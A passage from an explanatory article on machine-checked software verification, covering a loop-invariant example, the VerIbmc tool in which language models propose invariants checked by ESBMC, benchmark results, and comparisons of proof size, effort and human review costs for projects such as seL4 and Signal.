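- It holds before the loop, because x and y are both 0 and n is not negative.
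- Each pass preserves it. If x < n before the pass, then x + 1 <= n, and y + 2 = 2(x + 1).
- It implies the assertion when the loop ends. Then x >= n, so x = n and y = 2n.

VerIbmc first runs ESBMC on the program alone, which settles easy cases. Next, still without a language model, it uses fixed rules to generate comparisons between pairs of variables and constants, and keeps those that ESBMC can prove. In the example, this would produce `x <= n` but not `y == 2*x`, because that isn't a plain comparison between two variables. The language model then receives the proved facts and proposes what is missing. If ESBMC rejects the proposal, VerIbmc adds ESBMC's response to the next prompt. After a fixed number of failed rounds, it reports "unknown".

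*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* reports that the best open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431 of 499 problems (86.4%). The fixed rules solved 75 problems without a language model. With the help of these rules, Llama-3.1-8B, about a fifteenth the size of GPT-OSS-120B, solved 342. ESBMC reads the C program itself and checks every suggested invariant, so a bad one can only waste time.

The problems are short benchmark programs rather than software in everyday use, and each already contains the assertion to prove. The team also excluded 21 problems in which overflow was unavoidable. The results show that a company can keep its code private and still automate one difficult part of verification, but not that a local model could write a specification for Signal or prove a whole XML parser free of crashes.

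### Costs and remaining human work

For the proofs about large pieces of real code, the figures look like this next to those for seL4:

| Project | What the proof covers | Proof size | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, complete behaviour | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 compiled fuzz tests, no crashes | About 180 million lines | A few weeks |
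| AlphaProof Code | One compiled program that uses libsignal, security properties | About 6.5 million lines | Four weeks |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, because a few weeks of calendar time may include many people and much computation. Anthropic's article has 15 authors. If all of them had worked full-time on the proofs for four weeks, that would be a little over one person-year, not counting the work on earlier tools. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be a small fraction of the effort spent on seL4, and for much more code. However, seL4's proof establishes far more than the absence of crashes.

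Proofs of machine code are long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read these lines, but an agent may have to rewrite many of them when the program changes. A new compiler version can rearrange the instructions even if the source code stays the same. Klein and colleagues reported how much human work it took to repair seL4's proof after a change, but for these newer proofs, the effort of repair will depend mostly on how much of it agents can do alone.

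People still have to read the specifications and machine semantics that the proofs rest on, which are much shorter than the proofs but still long. For Signal, they come to about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's C code. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them once. Other projects can reuse the description of the processor, but the description of Signal's security has to be written and reviewed for Signal alone.

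Without proofs, the human work grows with the number of findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and that people had been able to review about 6,000 of them. Maaz and colleagues' expert reviewers spent an average of an hour on each serious bug report. At that rate, one person would need more than eleven years of full-time work to review the remaining 23,000 candidates.

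A machine-checked counterexample would shorten much of this review, because reviewers would not need to check whether the program can reach the reported state. They would still have to decide whether that state is bad, as the maintainers of python-dateutil did when the agent reported a bug involving Easter.
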